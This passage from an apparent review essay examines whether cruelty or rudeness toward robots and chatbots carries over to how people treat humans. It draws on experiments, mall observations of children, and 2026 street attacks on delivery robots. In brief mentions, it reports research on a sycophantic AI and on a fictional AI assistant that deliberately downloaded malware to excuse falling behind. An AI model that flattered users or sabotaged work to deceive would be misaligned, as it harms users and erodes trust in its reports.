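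Pleasant treatment by a machine may also cause problems. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports this effect over time in users of flattering AI systems. A user could be polite to such a system and still grow impatient with friends who disagree with him, so forbidding cruelty to chatbots would not prevent this.

### Machines that seem to have feelings

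Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied another way machines could affect how people treat each other. Their participants only watched or read about a machine and did not mistreat one. The researchers varied how emotionally and socially capable the machine seemed.

Kim and McGill reasoned that people who credit a machine with feelings see it as more like a human, but still think it has less of a mind than a person does. Seeing the two as more alike would therefore raise their opinion of the machine and lower their opinion of people. Kim and McGill tested this effect, which they call "assimilation-induced dehumanization", in five preregistered experiments with online participants.

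In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a search and rescue robot. People who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. Everyone then rated their support for three proposals from 1 to 7: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that tracked their movements. Average support was 3.04 among people who saw the robot dance and 2.64 among those who saw it do parkour, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was significant for the shakes and the capsule rooms but not for the wristbands.

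In the second experiment, 451 participants watched the same videos, but half of them also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. All of them then rated people in general on an eight-item scale of dehumanization, with statements such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Among participants who had not read about the extra abilities, the dancing robot led to more dehumanization than the parkour robot (3.32 against 2.99), but among those who had, it led to less (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill explain that X-ray vision reminds people that the robot is a different kind of thing, so they contrast human beings with it instead of seeing the two as alike. In a separate test, the superhuman abilities did not change how much mind people saw in the robot, so seeing a mind in a machine is not enough to lower someone's opinion of people.

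The third experiment tested which of a program's abilities matter. Its 651 participants each read about one of three fictitious medical programs. The average dehumanization score was 3.12 among those who read about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions, 2.92 for a diagnostic program with impressive analytical abilities, and 2.86 for a simple program that summarised surveys. The gap between the therapy and survey programs is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it suggests that apparent feeling has an effect that apparent intelligence does not.

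The last two experiments asked people to make real choices. In the fourth, 280 people read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. Those who read about gifted AI rated AI higher (41 against 27) and an ordinary person lower (78 against 83) on a scale from 0 (a mere object) to 100 (a fully developed human). Both groups then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. About 65 per cent of those who had read about gifted AI chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52 per cent of the others. However, an article praising AI might make people friendlier to a technology company without making them care less about its workers.

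In the fifth experiment, 331 people read about a customer service assistant. One version adapted its tone to customers' emotional needs, while the other prepared summaries so that customers would not have to repeat themselves to a human operator. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for human customer service staff. About 37 per cent of those who read about the first version donated, compared with 50 per cent of those who read about the second. A liking for Amazon cannot explain this difference, but some people may have thought that staff would need less help if a machine dealt with upset customers.

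Each result could have another explanation, but it is harder to find one that covers them all, and the reversal in the second experiment fits Kim and McGill's theory particularly well. But the effects are modest, and no participant met or spoke to the people they were supposedly mistreating. LSE, Kim's university, titled its summary *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, which is too strong for evidence based on a gift card and a 25-cent donation. Kim, quoted by Dolan (2025) in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, says that the research does not suggest AI is inherently harmful to social life, and that it would be important to understand how the effects develop over time.

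Kim and McGill's effect depends on how people see a machine, not on what they do to it. Someone who treats a robot very kindly because it seems to have feelings could therefore be more exposed to the effect than someone who kicks it as he would a vending machine. A law against cruelty to robots would not prevent this, and might make it worse if it encouraged people to think of robots as almost human. Flattery's advice to minimize the appearance of sentience would help with both this effect and any caused by cruelty to robots. Kim and McGill suggest that companies could also stress what their machines can do that people cannot, and tell customers clearly when they are about to speak to a human being.

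### Watching someone else mistreat a robot

A person might also learn bad behaviour by watching it, as Levy feared children would if they saw their parents hit a robot. Taeshik Gong, a professor of marketing at Hanyang University ERICA in South Korea, led experiments on customers who see another customer mistreat a service robot. *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026), a university-sponsored article in Times Higher Education, describes the results.

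Gong's team used videos of customers with robots and found two kinds of reaction to incivility. Some observers came to see it as normal, which the team calls behavioural contagion. Others felt empathy and moral concern. The reaction depended on how humanlike the robot was and on the observer's moral identity, roughly how important being a moral person was to them.

Gong also suggests that if people come to accept the mistreatment of robots, "this may spillover into how customers treat human staff". His experiments measured how people responded to the mistreatment of a robot, so they did not test this prediction. The prediction is reasonable, because a hotel guest who sees another guest insult a robot without consequences might conclude that the hotel tolerates rudeness. But the guest might instead see an obvious difference between a robot and a receptionist. Researchers could test the prediction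 by having people watch someone mistreat a robot and then deal with a human receptionist who does not know what they saw.

Gong suggests that designers give robots expressive eyes and emotive voices so that bystanders will feel for them. But if Kim and McGill are right, those features could lower people's regard for the human staff working beside the robots. Nobody appears to have measured both effects in the same experiment, so it is unclear which would be larger.

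### Spillover from one AI to others

Spillover can also occur but stay among machines. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 720 Americans read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. The assistant either followed standard procedure or disrupted everyone else's work by deliberately downloading malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct lowered people's opinion of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether chatbots or humans.

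In a second experiment, Manoli and colleagues named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 people about AIs and humans in general. After reading about a dishonest AI, people rated AIs as more inclined to act immorally (3.61 on a seven-point scale, against 2.51 after the neutral story) and less deserving of moral concern (3.65 against 4.28). Reading about a dishonest human did not significantly change how people rated humans in general. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but know from experience how much humans vary.

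The dishonest AI might have lowered participants' opinions of humans as well as AIs. To check this, the researchers analysed each participant's ratings of both together, and report that the results were consistent with an effect specific to AIs. The details are in a supplement, and the paper itself gives ratings of humans only after a human's misconduct. The experiment also concerned how people judge a wrongdoer, whereas the brutalization argument concerns how wrongdoing affects the wrongdoer.

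Still, the result shows that an attitude can spread from one machine to all machines without having to spread to people. Someone who gets used to insulting one chatbot might become ruder to every chatbot but stay polite to colleagues, as Nozick's point about baseballs would suggest. Manoli and colleagues also cite research by Chernyak and Gary in which children with a pet dog treated robot dogs better than other children did. If that reflects spillover, it runs from animals to robots, whereas the argument for protecting robots depends on spillover from robots to living beings.

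### Comparing the designs

Only Bernays and colleagues told people to treat a machine badly and then measured how they wrote to a person. In the longest experiment, people had ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

| Study | Contact with the machine | Measure towards humans | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernays and colleagues | Blaming, praising, being angry with or staying neutral towards ChatGPT | Tone of an email to an imaginary subordinate | Negative emotion 2.21 after blame, 1.38 after praise, out of 5 | One session |
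| Harrell and Traeger | Playing with a bot or a human | Cooperation with a new human partner | Less cooperation after playing with a bot | Until a later game |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Playing in a group with a member labelled AI or human | One decision about a member of the group | No detectable difference | One session |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games | Social health and relationships | No significant overall effect | 21 days |
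| Kim and McGill | Watching or reading about a machine with more or less apparent feeling | Views of people, support for harsh working conditions, a gift card choice and a donation | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations worse, reversed for a superhuman robot | One session |
| Gong's team, in Times Higher Education | Watching a customer mistreat a robot | None | Contagion or empathy towards the robot | Not a study of later treatment of staff |
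| Manoli and colleagues | Reading about an AI's or a human's misconduct | Ratings of humans in general | Spillover to other AIs; none from one human to all humans | One session |

The samples were too small for the negative results to rule out small effects. With 183 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If abusing robots had an effect as small as the correlation of 0.06 in the research on violent games, researchers would need about 2,200 people for the same chance of detecting it. They can recruit that many for an online game, but an experiment in which people mistreat a physical robot for weeks could probably detect only larger effects.

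## Observations of robots and AI assistants in everyday use

Experiments on spillover are artificial because the researchers decide what people do to a machine. Bartneck and Keijsers note that people are also unlikely to bully a robot in a laboratory, because they know they are being watched and want to make a good impression. Outside the laboratory, people attack robots for reasons of their own, some do it repeatedly, and many are children. But nobody assigns them to do it at random, so, as in studies of animal cruelty, people who are cruel or rude to machines may already have been cruel or rude to people.

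### Children in a Japanese shopping mall

The most detailed observations come from a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers sent out Robovie 2, a remotely operated robot. Kate Darling described the work in IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. The robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they refused, it went in the opposite direction. Children often blocked it on purpose, especially in groups without an adult. Some insulted it, including one who called it an idiot eight times, and others kicked and punched it. The researchers' list of serious abuse, quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015), also includes bending the joints of its arms and head.

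Over 13 days, the researchers obtained usable interviews from 23 children who had seriously abused the robot. They were between five and nine years old, and according to Big Think's *Children Will Lead the Crusade Against Our Robotic Masters*, 20 of them were boys. Most said they were curious about the robot's reaction or enjoyed abusing it, and a few were copying other children. About three quarters described the robot as human-like and only 13 per cent as machine-like. Half thought their actions were "stressful or painful" for it. In a later account, the researchers wrote more cautiously that about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse, which is not quite the same as suffering from it.

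These answers weaken Sweeney's objection for young children. She expects no spillover from robots to people because people know that robots feel nothing, but about half of these children apparently did not know this. Darling's worry that toddlers may not distinguish a robotic pet from a real one seems to apply to some older children too. However, a five-year-old who has just been hitting a robot may tell an adult that the robot felt pain because the child thinks that is the right answer.

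It is harder to tell from the abuse what the children are like. A boy who twists a robot's arm to see what happens may be no crueller than one who takes a clock apart, but a boy who believes the robot is in pain and enjoys hurting it does seem cruel. The interviews included children with each motive but none who left the robot alone, and those children may have thought it just as human-like. No one compared how children who abused the robot and children who left it alone treated their classmates, so the interviews cannot show whether the abusers were already bullies, let alone whether hitting a robot made them worse.

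Darling contrasts the mall with an informal test by the radio show Radiolab, in which children held a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby upside down. They held the doll for a long time and quickly released the hamster. The Furby protested loudly, and the children said they were worried about hurting it although they knew it was a toy. The difference may be due more to the situation than to the children, since the children who abused the robot in the mall were mostly in groups with no adult nearby.

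Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023), in *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, studied how groups contribute to robot abuse. They used the behaviour of nine children who seriously abused a robot to derive a model with four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then tested the earlier stages on 12 hours of data covering 522 children who visited the area, and the last stage on 40 hours covering 363 children who had physically abused the robot. At each stage, children were more likely to go further if others were present or were already doing the same thing. Encouragement from others was also associated with more severe abuse.

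This suggests that robot abuse spreads from child to child, much as Levy feared it would spread from parents to children. But these are correlations, and boys who like rough play may go to the mall together. The observations also ended when each child left the robot, so they show at most that abuse of a robot leads to more abuse of the same robot.

### Robots that run away or get angry

The mall researchers also tried to prevent the abuse by programming the robot to estimate the risk from the number of people nearby, their height and how long they had been interacting with it. When the risk was high, the robot moved away from anyone shorter than 1.4 metres and towards taller people or a crowd. This reduced the abuse, presumably because adults intervened or because children behave better in front of them, but the robot could not do its job while it was moving away.

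Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) report in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that attempts to arouse pity do not seem to work well to prevent robot abuse, and neither do polite or emotional words. In their laboratory experiment with children, a robot that expressed anger by shouting and waving its arm reduced the number of times children obstructed it. A robot that showed quiet anger did not, and neither did one that scolded the children by saying that people who are bullied almost always find it unpleasant.

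The experiment doesn't show that children respond to threats but not to appeals to sympathy. To make the robot seem intelligent, the researchers deliberately made its scolding slightly too difficult for a child to understand. But children who repeatedly ignore a robot's distress are close to the case Flattery describes.

### hitchBOT and the kicked robot dog

Adults attack robots too. hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot, had travelled thousands of miles with strangers' help before someone destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015. Many people responded with messages of support. Viewers of Boston Dynamics' videos objected when someone kicked the robot dog Spot and when an employee used a hockey stick to knock a box out of the hands of the humanoid robot Atlas. The company has since added a disclaimer to its videos that such treatment "does not irritate or harm the robot".

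People have also mourned robots. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, mention a memorial that people in Washington made for Steve, a security robot that had fallen into a fountain. In Japan, owners of AIBO robot dogs held Buddhist funerals for them after Sony stopped supporting the product.

These cases confirm that people show both cruelty and sympathy towards robots without a researcher to prompt them, but not what effect either has. To learn about spillover from the hitchBOT case, we would need to know how the attacker treated people before and after the attack, and how the attacker would have treated them if the robot had never come to Philadelphia. The outcry over Spot has the same limitation, since the people who objected may already have been unusually sympathetic. Coghlan and colleagues call the link between robots and human character uncertain,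 but suggest that if it exists, animals may be especially at risk because the law gives them so little protection.

### Delivery robots and robotaxis in 2026

Such incidents have become more common as companies have put robots on public streets. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes people kicking and toppling food delivery robots in several American cities. A man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez set a fallen robot back on its wheels and three hours later found a man kicking it. When Gonzalez tried to stop him, the man looked into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again.

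That man spoke to the robot as if it could take offence, which suggests that he was at least pretending to hurt someone. Other attackers seem to have different motives. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI". If they meant it, they were attacking a technology they disliked, as a protester might smash a surveillance camera, and may not have had to suppress any pity for the robot. The video drew nearly 2.5 million views, so they may also have wanted attention.

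Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports on Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who habitually stood in front of delivery robots. The mall researchers counted persistent obstruction as abuse, so her behaviour would count as repeated abuse under their definition. But a person can block a robot to object to its presence on the pavement, without any cruelty. A study that grouped her with the man in Los Angeles would reveal little about either of them.

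Curiosity explains some incidents, as it did in the mall. In March, people in Philadelphia kicked an Uber Eats robot until it fell over, then put it back on its wheels. Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas* quotes a statement that people often "test" how robots react when the robots are new to an area. A company has reason to hope this is true, but if it is, attacks should become rarer as the novelty fades.

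A man in Denver has trapped Waymo robotaxis behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times. He began when Waymo launched there in September, and police are not sure they can charge him, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. This is the kind of regular mistreatment that Flattery's premise requires. But a car shows no sign of pain when an egg hits it, and the man may have a commercial grievance. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his own car is registered to a firm that leases vehicles to a rival ride service.

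Some attacks on machines endanger people directly. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describes a passenger who was helpless and in grave danger while vandals attacked the car. Nishiwaki and colleagues warn that pushing a robot over can hurt someone. The duty not to attack an occupied taxi is a duty to the passenger and doesn't depend on how the attack affects the vandal's character.

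Humanoid robots may add another danger. A video from a Russian electronics shop appears to show one kicking a man who had pushed it. Ameesha S, in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, reports that some viewers thought the robot was defending itself and others suspected someone was controlling it remotely. Those who thought it was defending itself were more forgiving than Bartneck and Keijsers' participants, who tended to disapprove when a robot fought back.

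### How common the abuse is

News reports make robot abuse seem more typical than it probably is, because people rarely film robots making deliveries without incident. Kanda (2023), in *Moral interaction for social robots*, writes that most users have received such robots well, but some bully them. A spokeswoman for the robot company Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there had not been "an exceptional level" of vandalism in Philadelphia.

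For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets and found that people consistently gave way to them. Pedestrians kept a distance from one another but often not from the robots, and some casually opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. This looks more like indifference than hostility. People who treat a robot as street furniture are not suppressing sympathy, so Flattery's argument gives no reason to worry about them.

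Criminologists have studied animal abusers through their criminal records, but this method would work badly for people who attack robots. The chief executive of Serve Robotics, which makes delivery robots, told Semafor that the company does not call the police or try to identify attackers unless there is danger (*Robot companies contend with human mischief*, 2026). The attackers who acquire a record would therefore tend to be the most dangerous. For example, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that police arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo car. If researchers found that such men had also assaulted people, the finding might only reflect which robot attackers the police choose to arrest.

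### Voice assistants and chatbots

Many people talk to a voice assistant or chatbot every day, so if rudeness to machines affects how people talk to one another, the effect should be easiest to see among these users. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025), which describes a talking robot in a church, reports that abuse of such systems is common and often sexist. The robot had a female-sounding voice and ended a conversation if visitors repeatedly ignored its questions about the building. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore".

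The researchers were surprised, because people usually behave respectfully in a church. People mainly use the insult against women, so if Sparrow is right that it matters whom a robot represents, any spillover might mainly affect women. But it is at least as likely that the visitor already used such words about women and applied them to a machine that sounded like one. The incident also suggests that letting an AI system end abusive conversations, as Claude can, may anger the user, who might then take that anger out on someone else.

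Researchers could ask people how often they say "please" to an assistant and to their colleagues. If people were polite to both, this would probably reflect upbringing more than any effect of the assistant. If they were polite to colleagues but curt with assistants, that would be evidence that curtness toward assistants need not carry over to people, although a short command may also be the easiest way to operate a device.

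Real chat logs don't rely on people's own accounts of their manners, which may be exaggerated. They can show how often users insult a chatbot, what provokes them and whether the insults get worse over months. However, a program that searches for abusive words will also flag novelists writing dialogue and researchers testing the system. Even complete logs don't show how users speak to other people.

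Families are better to study, because children are still learning how to talk to people and parents can observe how they talk to both people and devices. But a device may change family life even if everyone is polite to it. Naggita (2022) cites research suggesting that an Alexa smart speaker may take over activities such as telling stories and singing lullabies, and that in families who bought a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, more members took part in the cleaning, especially men and children. So if a child becomes ruder after a smart speaker arrives, it might be because the parents now talk to the child less, rather than because the child has got used to giving orders.

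To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign families either an assistant that responds only to polite requests or one that also obeys blunt commands. They would record how the children asked their parents and friends for things before the device arrived and again several months later. Both groups would have the same device, so if only the children who could give blunt commands became ruder to people, the habit of giving them would be the likely cause.
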